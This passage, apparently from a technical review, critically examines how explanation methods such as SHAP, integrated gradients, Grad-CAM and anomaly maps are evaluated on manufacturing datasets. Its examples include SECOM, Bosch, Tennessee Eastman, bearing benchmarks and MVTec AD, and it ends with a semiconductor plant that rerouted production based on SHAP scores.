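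The pass/fail results are also hard to predict. The donors' best baseline used 40 selected features, caught 59% of the failing units and rejected 26% of the good ones. At those rates, it would catch about 61 failing units and reject about 383 good ones across the whole dataset, so about 86% of its alarms would be false.

Chance associations are a further problem when there are nearly six times as many features as failures. Even if no feature were related to failure, about 30 of the 591 would pass the usual 5% significance test. An engineer who knew what the features measured could rule out some of these immediately, such as a temperature from a machine with no physical bearing on the test. With only column numbers, the engineer can't tell these features from the ones that are related to failure.

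Ghahramani and Zhou (2026), in *CLAIRE*, combined an autoencoder with a classifier and applied them to SECOM and Tennessee Eastman. They then used a method from game theory to find the inputs that contributed most to separating failures from successes, and they write that this provides "actionable and domain-relevant insights". It is hard to see how this is true for SECOM, where the method can at best show that a certain column matters. Outsiders don't know whether that column is a gas flow or a test voltage, let alone which way to adjust it.

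The German company Bosch released its production-line data in 2016 for a contest on Kaggle. The training set covers about 1.18 million parts, of which 6,879 (0.58%) failed. Shvalika and colleagues count 4,264 features, about 970 of them numeric, from 52 workstations. *Failure Prediction in Production Line Based on Federated Learning* (2021) decodes L1_S24_F1695 as feature 1695, measured at station 24 of production line 1. A Bosch engineer could presumably find out what this feature measures, but outsiders can't, so they can't judge an explanation that relies on it. Suppose SHAP values rank F1695 first and high readings push the prediction towards failure. If F1695 is a press force, the explanation is believable and a reason to check the press. If it is a reading from a test bench at the end of the line, the model is only reproducing the test result.

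The gaps in the table make this worse. Parts take different routes through the stations, so only about 5% of the numeric cells contain a value. Shvalika and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros or with averages of neighbouring readings. After that, a large SHAP value for F1695 might mean that the reading was unusual, or only that the part passed through station 24.

Researchers have mostly responded by not trying to identify the causes of failures. *Machine Learning, Linear and Bayesian Models for Logistic Regression* (2016), an early analysis of the contest data, treats failures as a random process because the features are anonymous. Golendukhina and colleagues mistakenly describe the data as coming from chocolate soufflé production rather than Bosch's assembly lines, and no column name would have alerted the reviewers to the error.

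Bosch has also published data that an engineer can interpret. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists 2,700 vibration recordings, collected over two years from milling machines in a working plant, with a description of the normal and abnormal processes. A machinist could compare an explanation of one recording with what the tool was doing at the time, but this would only test whether the explanation is plausible. *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* used pictures and machine sounds that its researchers could interpret, and concluded that the explanations matched physical defects and faults. Only the researchers judged the match, and they used no numerical measure.

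### A plant with an answer key

The Tennessee Eastman process is a computer model of a chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers. Gases react in a reactor, a condenser and a separator recover the liquid product, a stripper removes leftover reactants, and a compressor sends unreacted gas back to the reactor. The simulation produces 41 measurements, such as temperatures and compositions, and 12 variables that the control system can adjust, most of them valves. It can also inject 20 faults, and the causes of all but fault 20 are documented. If the simulator disturbs the reactor's cooling water, for example, a correct explanation should point to the reactor's cooling.

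Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, used this answer key to compare two explanation methods. They applied the methods to a model they had built in 2022 to identify which fault is present. The model is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series of measurements step by step and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It was right 99% of the time on the two faults they examined most closely.

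One of the methods was SHAP. The other, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, which is a reference set of readings, and moves in a straight line to the actual readings. At each point on the way it measures how sensitive the model's output is to each input. With $F$ for the output, $x$ for the actual readings and $x'$ for the baseline, the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+a(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

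The integral is the average sensitivity along the path, and the factor in front is the distance the input has moved. An input that hasn't changed from the baseline therefore scores zero. Unlike SHAP, the method needs a model with usable gradients, so it works on a neural network but not on the random forest for crimps. The choice of baseline affects the scores, much as the choice of replacement for an "unknown" feature does in SHAP.

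Gravanis and colleagues averaged each input's scores over the first 100 time steps after each fault began, then rescaled them so that the average over all 53 inputs was zero. Using their knowledge of the process, they also grouped the faults by the part of the plant each should affect and checked whether the inputs with high scores belonged to that part. They did not count how many explanations were correct.

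| Fault | What the simulator changes | Highest scores, integrated gradients | Highest scores, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Feed of reactant A is lost | Valve for A | Valve for A |
| 7 | Pressure drops in the supply of C | Valve for that feed | Valve for that feed |
| 11 | Temperature of the reactor's cooling water varies | Reactor cooling valve, reactor temperature | Reactor temperature, reactor cooling valve |
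| 8 | Mix of A, B and C in one feed varies | Reactor cooling water outlet temperature, reactor cooling valve | Compressor work, separator cooling water outlet temperature |
| 12 and 18 | Condenser cooling varies | Differs from SHAP | Preferred by the researchers |
| 20 | Unknown | Differs from SHAP | No answer to check against |

Integrated gradients and SHAP agreed on most faults, and their shared answers were usually sensible. For faults that act directly on the reactor, both identified the same three inputs: the reactor's temperature, the temperature of its cooling water at the outlet, and the valve that controls the cooling water. This was clearest for fault 11, where the valve scored 5.01 with integrated gradients and 4.00 with SHAP, and the reactor temperature scored 4.34 and 5.74. Most other inputs scored slightly below zero.

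The three highlighted inputs point to the right subsystem, but not to the exact cause. The simulator disturbs the inlet temperature of the cooling water, which no sensor in the plant measures, so no feature attribution could have identified it. The same inputs also dominate for a sticking cooling valve and for poor heat transfer in the reactor, which need different repairs, so an operator who saw only these inputs would not know which fault to fix.

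The methods disagreed on four faults. Three of them (faults 8, 12 and 18) belong to the group that Gravanis and colleagues expected to affect the reactor only indirectly, and the fourth has no known cause. So the methods disagreed where the fault had no strong effect close to its source. In fault 8, the composition of an incoming feed varies at random. Integrated gradients gave 6.37 to the outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water, while SHAP gave 5.04 to the compressor's work and 2.28 to the outlet temperature of the separator's cooling water.

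Gravanis and colleagues cautiously favour SHAP. They argue that the control system absorbs disturbances far from the root cause, so the inputs that deviate most from normal should be close to it, and SHAP's choices deviated more than the other method's. This argument is weak because a good controller can hold a reading steady right beside the fault, and the disturbance then shows up in a valve. The plant also measures the shares of A, B and C in the gas entering the reactor. These seem much closer to the cause than the compressor, but neither method scored any of them above 0.43, so an operator who followed either explanation would have started in the wrong place. SHAP also gave the stripper temperature −3.19, its second-largest score in absolute size. This suggests that the reading counted strongly against fault 8, but the paper's discussion does not mention it.

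### What the simulator cannot test

The known cause of a fault doesn't show which readings the LSTM used to identify it. If the LSTM identified fault 8 from a distant symptom such as the compressor's work, SHAP's explanation was faithful, even though the compressor had nothing to do with the cause. Replacing the compressor readings with normal ones, as with the spliced crimp curve, would test whether the LSTM relied on them. Comparing explanations with known causes doesn't separate the LSTM's errors from the explanation method's, and the two explanation methods disagreed about the same LSTM.

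The simulated faults also come from a fixed list. Once the LSTM identifies fault 8, the operator can look up the cause, so the explanation adds little. An explanation would help most with a fault that nobody had anticipated, but these tests contain none. A real plant also has sensors that drift or fail, products that change, and records with gaps like SECOM's. The simulation has no operators, so it cannot show whether the explanation would have helped anyone find the valve sooner.

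### The same bearings in training and test

Researchers who study rotating machinery have an equally popular benchmark, recorded at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. It uses rolling bearings, which support a shaft on balls that roll between an inner and an outer ring. Staff there cut small pits into rings and balls, mounted the bearings on a motor and recorded the vibration for about 10 seconds at each of four motor loads. As in the simulated plant, the cause of every fault is known, but these signals are real. The data cover only a few damaged bearings and one pair of healthy ones.

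Researchers usually cut the recordings into short pieces and assign them at random to training and test data, or they train on some loads and test on others. Either way, signals from the same physical bearing end up in both sets. This is data leakage, in which the test contains information that the model would not have in use. A model can then recognise the bearing and assign the label it learned for that bearing, without learning the signs of damage.

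Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*. Earlier comparisons had changed the training data along with the test data, so a lower score might have come from training on fewer bearings. Vieira and colleagues kept the trained neural network fixed and changed only the test signals. For Case Western, they trained on three recordings at a time, one for each type of fault, for each of 12 combinations of load and pit size. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a signal with a certain fault a higher score than a signal without it. Guessing gives 50%. They adapted this procedure to bearing data from Paderborn and Ottawa. The ranges in the table cover three ways of presenting the signal to the network.

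| Test signals | Case Western | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings not used in training | 63–64% | 54–77% | 87–90% |
| Same bearings, other load or stage of damage | 99.8–100% | 87–92% | 90–94% |
| Later part of the same recordings | 100% | 98.6–100% | 99.9–100% |

The drop for Case Western probably overstates the effect of leakage alone. Each pit size belongs to a different bearing, so the unseen bearings also had damage of an unseen size, and three recordings are very little to train on. Still, the pattern holds in all three datasets, and the leaky scores are useless for telling a good model from a bad one. With a larger training set of 12 damaged Case Western bearings, a random forest reached 85% on unseen bearings and the best version of the neural network reached 75%. On the Ottawa data, the network reached 93% and the random forest 86%.

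Data leakage between training and test sets is still the norm. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight split the data at random, nine split it by a condition such as load, and one did not describe its split. All 18 reported results above 94%.

Leakage makes explanations misleading as well as inflating test scores. Vieira and colleagues examined one of their networks and found that the internal features with the most weight had similar values for all recordings of the same bearing, but inconsistent values for other bearings with the same fault. A faithful explanation of this network would therefore describe characteristics of individual bearings, which a reader who also saw a perfect test score could reasonably mistake for signs of damage.

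The random forest's inputs are easier to check. A ball rolling over a pit causes a small knock, and the knocks repeat at a rate that depends on the shaft speed, the bearing's geometry and the pit's location. The forest used the vibration strength at these rates, along with general measures such as the signal's overall strength. If SHAP values showed that the forest relied on vibration at the outer-ring rate for a bearing with a pit in its outer ring, an engineer could recognise the explanation as physically right.

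### Staged damage and invented failures

Making defects on purpose overcomes the scarcity of examples and supplies the cause of each defect along with its label, but deliberate damage may not resemble real damage. The Paderborn collection has 12 bearings with artificial damage and 14 that wore out in accelerated lifetime tests. Its creators found that models trained on the artificial damage did poorly on the natural damage, and Vieira and colleagues left the artificially damaged bearings out of their experiments for this reason. Hofmann and colleagues cut strands off crimps by hand, so those defects may not resemble real ones either.

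Another remedy is to generate additional failures by computer. A common method, SMOTE, adds an invented case somewhere between a rare failure and a similar one. Shvalika and colleagues tried 15 models on five manufacturing datasets, including Bosch's, and then combined the best model for each with invented cases, additional features and filled gaps in the data. The F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are true, rose by up to 48%. This improved prediction, but invented cases make explanations less reliable, because a point halfway between two failures with different causes describes a part that no machine made. The invented cases also have to be added after the data is split into training and test sets, or near-copies of the test failures will leak into training.

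Some datasets are entirely synthetic. Golendukhina and colleagues include one that Matzka published in 2020 to address the scarcity of well-documented maintenance data. It has named inputs with units, such as torque and tool wear, and five types of machine failure. This makes it convenient for checking explanations, but recovering a pattern that the dataset's creator put in is a fairly easy test for a method.

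### An assembly line with a map of causes

In *causalAssembly*, Göbler, Windisch and colleagues (2023), from Bosch, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, tried to produce realistic factory data with known correct answers. They used 98 measurements on each of 15,581 parts at five stations of a real assembly line to build a program that generates data for artificial parts. The machines at these stations press a component such as a valve or pin into a slightly smaller hole, and some then deform the surrounding material to lock it in place. The program comes with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each measurement to those it directly influences.

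Process experts first drew the causal arrows within each of the ten manufacturing processes, where the physics is well understood. Between processes, they knew only that a later process cannot influence an earlier one. Göbler and colleagues therefore drew every possible arrow from earlier processes to later ones, then used regression to remove those where the earlier measurement did not help to predict the later one. Finally, they trained a variant of the random forest to learn how each measurement varies with its direct causes. The program simulates a new part by sampling its measurements one after another in causal order. Bosch could publish the program without publishing the real measurements.

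The generated parts follow the graph exactly, even where the graph is wrong about the real line, so they are a fair test for algorithms that infer causes from data. Göbler and colleagues tested standard algorithms by counting the arrows that would have to be added, removed or reversed to correct each one's graph. On the full line, with 5,000 generated parts in each of 100 runs, the algorithms did no better than a graph with no arrows. On one station with 16 measurements, most did better than a baseline that guesses the causal order at random. The algorithms ran with default settings and did not use the order of the stations, so tuning them and including that order might improve the results.

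Göbler and colleagues did not test SHAP or similar methods, but their program would allow a test that the other datasets don't. Suppose an oversized pin raises two force readings, and a model uses the second to predict a leak. A high SHAP value for the second force would be faithful to the model, yet adjusting that force might have no effect on the leak, because the pin causes both the reading and the leak. With the graph, a researcher can check whether a highlighted measurement causes the outcome or is only correlated with it, which is much of what makes an explanation actionable. The arrows between processes are the weak point, because they come from regression and not from the experts, and an engineer tracing a defect back along the line would need them most.

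## Image benchmarks and models that are right for the wrong reason

Explanations seem easier to test on pictures than on SECOM, because anyone can see a scratch on a metal nut, while outsiders cannot know what SECOM's columns measure. The best-known public image collection, MVTec AD, also includes a mask marking the defective pixels in every defective picture, so researchers can check whether a heat map points to the right spot. However, a detector can pick out the defective pictures without relying on the defects. Kauffmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that detectors with good scores on MVTec AD relied heavily on fine pixel noise and missed many more defects when a change in image processing smoothed that noise away.

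### A benchmark that detectors had nearly solved

MVTec, a company that makes machine-vision software, released MVTec AD in 2019. It has 5,354 colour photographs of five textures (carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood) and ten objects (bottle, cable, capsule, hazelnut, metal nut, pill, screw, toothbrush, transistor and zipper). *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023) counts 3,629 training images, all of sound items, and 1,725 test images, a split that suits anomaly detection. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), a survey of explainable anomaly detection, counts 73 types of defect in the test images. Nearly three quarters of the test images are defective, so scores on them are a poor guide to how many false alarms a plant would get.

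Detectors now score close to the maximum. CodeSOTA's *Visual anomaly detection, the industrial gold standard* (2026), a public leaderboard, lists two well-known detectors, SimpleNet and PatchCore, at 99.6% and 99.1% AUROC, the measure used earlier for the bearings. Scores for locating defects are also close together. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, note that the best models often differ by less than one percentage point, too little to rank them, because chance in training also changes the results. AUROC only compares scores with one another, so even with a detector at 99%, a factory still has to choose the score above which to reject a part.

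MVTec AD 2, the 2025 successor, has more than 8,000 images of eight new products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some products are transparent, some lie in overlapping heaps, and some defects are extremely small. The training images again show only good items, but the lighting in some test images differs from the lighting in training. MVTec keeps the masks for part of the test set secret and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it harder to tune a detector to them. The licence forbids commercial use.

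The main score is now the F1 score for pixels, which combines the share of marked pixels that are really defective with the share of defective pixels that the detector marks. Suppose a scratch covers 1,000 pixels and the detector marks 1,500, of which 750 lie on the scratch. Half of the marked pixels are right and three quarters of the scratch is covered, so the F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.50\times0.75}{0.50+0.75}=0.60$$

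An inspector would easily find that scratch, so a score of 60% is better than it sounds. However, the server pools all the pixels in a product's test set, so false marks on good items also lower the score.

| Detector | Same lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, winner of the 2025 challenge | 53.81% | 51.43% |
| SuperADD, 2026 | 57.42% | 54.35% |

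The first three rows come from *From Benchmarks to Reality* by Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), who ran a public challenge on the new dataset. The last comes from *SuperADD* by Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), an entry to the following year's challenge by a team mostly from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. PatchCore's 99.1% is for ranking whole images, while its 3.7% is for marking the right pixels at a fixed threshold on much harder images, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

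The averages also hide large differences between products. SuperADD scored 88% on fabric, where one of the defects is a piece of cloth lying on top of the material. On cans, where some defects are barely visible to the human eye, it scored 12%, and 0.4% under mixed lighting. It scored 56% on sheet metal, compared with ISVL's 70%.

SuperAD, the 2025 entry on which SuperADD builds, picked the threshold for each product that gave the best F1 score on test images with known defects. A plant with a new product has no such images. Roming and colleagues set their thresholds from images of defect-free products alone and used the same settings for all eight products, as the 2026 rules required, so their score is closer to what a factory could expect.

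### From distances to an anomaly map

PatchCore and SuperADD both work by comparing small pieces of a picture with pieces of good products:

1. An engineer passes pictures of good products through a network that other people have already trained on general images. The network turns each small square of the picture into a vector, a list of numbers that describes how the square looks. SuperADD uses squares of 16 by 16 pixels and a network with about 840 million parameters.
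2. The software stores these vectors in a memory bank and drops near-duplicates, such as the many squares of plain background.
3. For a new picture, the software computes the vectors in the same way and measures the distance from each one to the nearest vector in the bank.
4. It puts each distance back in the position of its square. The resulting grid is the anomaly map, and enlarging and colouring it gives a heat map.

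With $\phi_k(x)$ for the vector of square $k$ in picture $x$, and $u_j$ for the stored vectors, the distance for one square and PatchCore's score for the whole picture are

$$s_k(x)=\min_j\lVert\phi_k(x)-u_j\rVert,\qquad o(x)=\max_k s_k(x)$$

Suppose most squares of a bottle have distances of about 1, and a square on the chipped rim has a distance of 4.2. The picture's score is then 4.2, and the map is brightest at the rim. If the threshold is 2, the system rejects the bottle. To set its threshold, SuperADD holds back one eighth of the good training pictures, finds the distance that 95% of their values stay below, and multiplies it by 1.3 to 1.5. Detectors that reconstruct the picture, like the autoencoder, get their map from the difference between the picture and the reconstruction.

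An anomaly map and a Grad-CAM map can look the same on a screen, but they are produced differently. The anomaly map is computed first, and the bottle is rejected if the map's largest value exceeds a threshold, so the brightest square is the one that caused the rejection. Grad-CAM starts from a finished verdict and works backwards through the network's gradients, so the area it highlights is not guaranteed to be the area that determined the verdict.

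The guarantee covers only the raw distances. SuperADD then joins broken lines and fills closed shapes to produce its final result, so some of the marked pixels may not have been unusual themselves. The raw map is also coarse, with one value for roughly 26 by 26 pixels of the original photograph. Roming and colleagues report that the detector often misses very thin scratches, a single hair in fruit jelly and missing parts, such as the contents of an empty vial. The last failure is probably inherent to the method, because each square of an empty vial may look much like a square of some good vial.

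Even a perfectly faithful map doesn't show what caused the distance. The 4.2 at the rim might come from the chip, a reflection or camera noise, and the map would look the same in all three cases.

### What the detectors were using

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his owner. Researchers use the name for a model that gets the right answer from an irrelevant cue. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared explanations of several detectors with the pixel masks. Every detector relied on irrelevant cues in at least some cases, each in a different way, and combining the detectors reduced this reliance.

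Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) went further and examined what kind of cue the detectors used. They focused mainly on D2Neighbors, a simple detector that shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and compares it, pixel by pixel, with all the good training pictures. Its score is a smoothed distance to the nearest ones. Because it compares whole pictures at once, it has no anomaly map to inspect.

The researchers therefore used layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that starts from the score and divides it up step by step, back towards the input. The first step divides the score among the training pictures, with the nearest ones receiving most of it. The second divides each share among spatial frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad waves that capture the shading across a bottle to very fine ones that capture changes from one pixel to the next. If $v_k$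 is wave pattern $k$, the squared distance between a new picture $x$ and a training picture $u$ splits exactly into one term for each wave:

$$\lVert x-u\rVert^2=\sum_k\bigl(v_k^{\top}(x-u)\bigr)^2$$

Every wave enters this sum with the same weight. A model trained on labelled defects can learn to ignore the finest waves if they don't help tell good parts from bad ones, but a plain distance always includes them. The explanations showed that these high frequencies accounted for much of the anomaly scores, although they had little to do with the defects.

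An ordinary heat map, which shows only locations, would probably not have revealed this. Because the noise is spread over the whole picture, the map would have had a faint glow everywhere and perhaps a brighter patch at the defect, which many readers would have found reassuring. The problem became visible only when the explanation was in terms of frequencies.

### A smoother picture and more missed defects

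Kauffmann and colleagues then tested whether the reliance on noise did any harm. The first version of their detector shrank the photographs by nearest-neighbour resizing, which is fast but leaves jagged edges and noise because it keeps some pixels and discards the rest. To imitate a change after installation, they resized the test photographs with a better method, which smooths the result by averaging neighbouring pixels. A plant could make the same change by updating an image library, and a person would probably think the pictures had improved.

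With the new resizing, the share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its image-level F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old resizing, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Cleaner pictures can cause a detector to miss defects. Suppose a good part scores 10 under the old resizing, of which 8 is noise, and a defect adds 4. A threshold of 12 separates the two. Smoothing removes noise from the new picture but not from the stored training pictures, so the noise term might drop from 8 to 4. The good part now scores 6 and the defective one 10, so both pass. The defect still adds 4, but the threshold was set when scores included more noise.

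Based on this explanation, the researchers blurred the pictures before passing them to the detector, to remove the finest waves. This almost removed the difference between the two kinds of resizing and slightly improved the scores even on the original pictures, which suggests that the noise had been hurting the detector all along. The same repair worked for PatchCore, which compares features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels and had suffered less from the new resizing.

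This is good evidence that the explanation had found a real cause, since removing the cue it pointed to removed the failure. But the figures are averages over only five of the fifteen MVTec AD categories, and the researchers simulated the change in processing. Their most detailed explanations are of a detector much simpler than the ones that now lead the benchmarks. An engineer who knew about the update could also have rebuilt the detector from training pictures resized in the new way. Unlike rebuilding, the blur protects against changes nobody has noticed, but it could wipe out hairline scratches, which the newer benchmark contains and the older detectors are already poor at finding.

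The result also makes it harder to grade explanations by comparing them with defect masks. If a detector relies on noise, a faithful explanation of it will match the mask worse than an unfaithful one that simply outlines the defect. For this reason, the review *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* warns that accurate MVTec AD detectors that rely on spurious cues can skew a comparison of explanation methods.

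### Randomising the weights

A post-hoc heat map may not depend on the model at all. An edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines, would produce a convincing picture of a screw without using the network that inspected it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test for this. The test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer from the output backwards, or in one layer at a time, and computes the heat map again. This removes what the network learned in those layers, so a map that explained that learning should change.

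For the function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, a gradient-based explanation gives the pair $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. A second test trains the network on shuffled labels, which have no real relation to the inputs, and again compares the maps.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (a variant of Grad-CAM with sharper-looking maps), produced maps that hardly depended on the model or its training data, although they did well on other measures. Such maps can look excellent in a report on casting defects but be useless for finding out why the model failed.

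*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the choice of task can distort the result. In an ordinary photograph one object dominates, so a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object. The researchers instead built pictures that contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this test because its maps highlighted the correct object for each model and looked clearly different from the maps of a random network. The researchers still agree that nobody should use a map that is independent of the model, but they object to declaring a method useless based on one kind of picture.

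Researchers still use the randomisation test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised. Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong place. An industrial photograph of one centred part on a plain background is also the kind of picture on which the critics expect the test to mislead.

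### Two accurate models with different maps

The wafer-map study by Jia and colleagues shows that Grad-CAM can go badly wrong on industrial images. Two of their networks, ResNet18 with an added attention module and DenseNet121, both classified defect patterns with a balanced accuracy of about 90%. Yet their Grad-CAM maps rarely highlighted the same quarter of the wafer. ResNet18's maps highlighted nearly the same spot in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect, and most of DenseNet121's highlighted a spot in the lower left or lower right.

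A map that barely changes between products cannot explain why the model rejected a particular one. Across the test wafers, the rank correlation between the maps and the actual positions of the failed chips was 0.04 for ResNet18 and 0.02 for DenseNet121, both indistinguishable from zero. The researchers checked for common programming problems, such as zero gradients at the chosen layer, and found none.

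In the clearest case, DenseNet121 correctly classified a wafer with a cluster of failed chips in the middle, but its Grad-CAM map was hottest in the lower left corner. Occlusion sensitivity, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the model's output changes, highlighted the middle for the same wafer and model. Occlusion is more believable here because it directly measures how each part affects the output. An inspector who saw only the Grad-CAM map would have looked in the wrong place. Experiments with a simulated chocolate line show how people use such highlights.

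The pictures were small, which left Grad-CAM only a very coarse grid and probably made the problem worse. The researchers got different results on photographs from MVTec AD, so they treat their findings as specific to the data and the task.

The maps from a third network, ViT-Tiny, had a correlation of 0.32 with the failed chips. They came from attention rollout, which multiplies together the weights the network uses to pass information between parts of the picture. ViT-Tiny had the best maps but was also the least accurate model, with a balanced accuracy of about 80%, so choosing it would have meant catching fewer defects.

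On the deletion test, where lower is better, RISE scored about 0.1 for all four networks, about half of the next-best method's 0.211. The comparison favours RISE somewhat, because RISE and the deletion test both blank out parts of the picture. RISE also used 4,000 masked copies of each image. Jia and colleagues suggest using RISE offline to audit heat maps from faster methods, which seems sensible for a plant that wants a heat map within its cycle time.

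### Correcting the labels with heat maps

Kauffmann and colleagues used an explanation to correct the detector's input, whereas Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025), in *XEdgeAI*, used explanations to correct the training labels. Their system inspects industrial assets with a segmentation model, DeepLabv3Plus, which assigns every pixel of an image to a category. Unlike an anomaly detector, it learns from images in which people have outlined each object by hand, and it reproduces their mistakes.

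After training a first model, the team computed heat maps with RISE and nine methods from the Grad-CAM family. They graded the methods on three measures of plausibility, including the overlap between the heat map and the labelled area, and two of faithfulness. The faithfulness measures were the deletion test and its reverse, insertion, which adds the highlighted pixels to a blank picture and measures how quickly the model's confidence returns. Domain experts used the maps from the best method to recommend changes to the outlines, and the team retrained the model on the corrected pictures. They then compressed the improved model to run on a phone, where a language model that accepts pictures puts the result into words.

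Nguyen and colleagues report that the corrected labels substantially improved segmentation and that the much smaller model on the phone remained competitive in accuracy. The work shows that someone other than an operator can act on a heat map. The expert who corrects labels has time to look at many pictures and can act on a pattern, such as a model that keeps responding to the area around a part because the outlines were drawn too wide.

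The three plausibility measures used to choose the method reward maps that agree with the existing labels, but the maps were meant to show where those labels were wrong. A method that faithfully revealed a labelling mistake would score lower on these measures. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the explanations, because experts who recheck their labels will correct some errors even without heat maps. Separating the two effects would require a second group of experts to revise the same images without the maps, followed by the same retraining.

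## A semiconductor factory that changed its machine routing

In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) used SHAP values to pick out two of the 200 production steps at a Swiss chip plant. The plant then sent parts of one batch through different machines at those steps, and the wafers on the recommended route lost about a quarter as many chips as those on the worst route. In the crimping and injection-moulding studies, nobody changed a production process because of an explanation and then measured the result.

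### Two hundred steps and one test at the end

The plant, in Lenzburg, belonged to Hitachi ABB Power Grids, now Hitachi Energy, which makes semiconductors for trains, wind turbines and power lines. The study examined the production of a transistor chip made from silicon wafers, which go through 200 processes in batches of 25. Some processes introduce impurities into the silicon to change how it conducts. Others grow insulating layers, print patterns with ultraviolet light, etch material away or deposit metal. At the end the plant cuts each wafer into 62 chips, tests every chip electrically under realistic conditions and scraps those that fail.

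Only this last test measures the yield, so a poor result doesn't show which of the 200 processes went wrong. Senoner and colleagues had records of 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 parameters for each batch. Some parameters describe a machine, such as its average pressure, and others describe the wafers, such as a layer's thickness or the number of scratches. Company engineers knew what each parameter meant and which process it came from, information that outsiders lack for the SECOM dataset.

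To keep the real yields secret, the company rescaled them. If $\mu$ is the share of a batch's chips that pass, the scaled yield is

$$y=100\times\frac{\mu-\mu_{\min}}{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\min}}$$

The worst batch in the data has a scaled yield of 0 and the best has 100. The average is 82.1, with a standard deviation of 12.3. Half of the batches score above 85.5, and about a tenth score below 65, which the company considers low.

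The model used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on 957 batches and tested it on the other 240. Its predictions were off by 6.2 units on average, compared with 9.1 for always guessing the mean, so most of the variation in yield remained unexplained. This limits the SHAP explanations, which can only divide up what the model has learned.

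### From SHAP values to a score for each process

Write $\phi_{ij}$ for the SHAP value of parameter $j$ in batch $i$, in units of scaled yield. The importance of a parameter is the average size of its SHAP values over all $M$ training batches, ignoring the sign:

$$\Phi_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|\phi_{ij}|$$

The importance of process $k$ is the sum over $P_k$, the set of parameters that belong to it:

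$$\Theta_k=\sum_{j\in P_k}\Phi_j$$

Suppose a process has two parameters and there are two batches. The SHAP values are +3 and −1 in the first batch and −4 and −2 in the second. The first parameter has an importance of 3.5 and the second 1.5, so the process scores 5.0.

Ignoring the signs prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, as they did in the coloured band for crimps. Adding up the parameters also combines importance that the model has spread among sensors with nearly the same readings, as happened along the crimp curve. However, a process with many sensors could get a high score from many tiny values. This probably mattered little at Lenzburg, where 159 of the 200 processes scored below 0.1.

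A high score means that differences in the process go along with differences in yield. Senoner and colleagues looked for variation because the process records may show what was different about the better batches, which engineers could then copy. They first narrowed the list of processes, because listing every conceivable improvement for all 200 would have been far too much work.

Process 25, which implants impurities, came first with a score of 4.18. Process 166, an etching step, came second with 2.30. The researchers selected only these two because the plant had agreed to test two changes. When they replaced gradient boosting with a random forest, the ranking of the processes hardly changed (rank correlation 0.93) and the same two stayed on top. This suggests the result doesn't depend on the type of model, although both models learned from the same records and could share the same misleading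 patterns.

### Choosing machines instead of settings

In both processes, the parameters ranked as important were measurements, which nobody could set directly. The plant's process engineers pointed out that these measurements could depend on which machine was used. The plant could choose among three machines for process 25 and four for process 166.

Senoner and colleagues therefore calculated a score for each machine. With $I_k^q$ for the batches that used machine $q$ at process $k$, the score is

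$$\Psi_k^q=\frac{1}{|I_k^q|}\sum_{i\in I_k^q}\;\sum_{j\in P_k}\phi_{ij}$$

This time the scores keep their plus or minus signs, to show whether a machine is associated with higher or lower yields. If the first batch in the small example had used machine A and the second machine B, A would score +2 and B would score −6.

| Process | Machine | Average contribution to predicted yield |
|---|---|---|
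| 25 (implantation) | QI613 | −13.40 |
| | QI614 | −11.42 |
| | QI615 | +2.40 |
| 166 (etching) | QP211 | −0.86 |
| | QP212 | +1.57 |
| | QP232 | −12.54 |
| | QP233 | −13.48 |

The recommendation was to use QI615 for process 25 and QP212 for process 166. The company confirmed that this created no bottleneck. It could give the remaining machines other implantation and etching work, which, according to the model, did not affect the yield.

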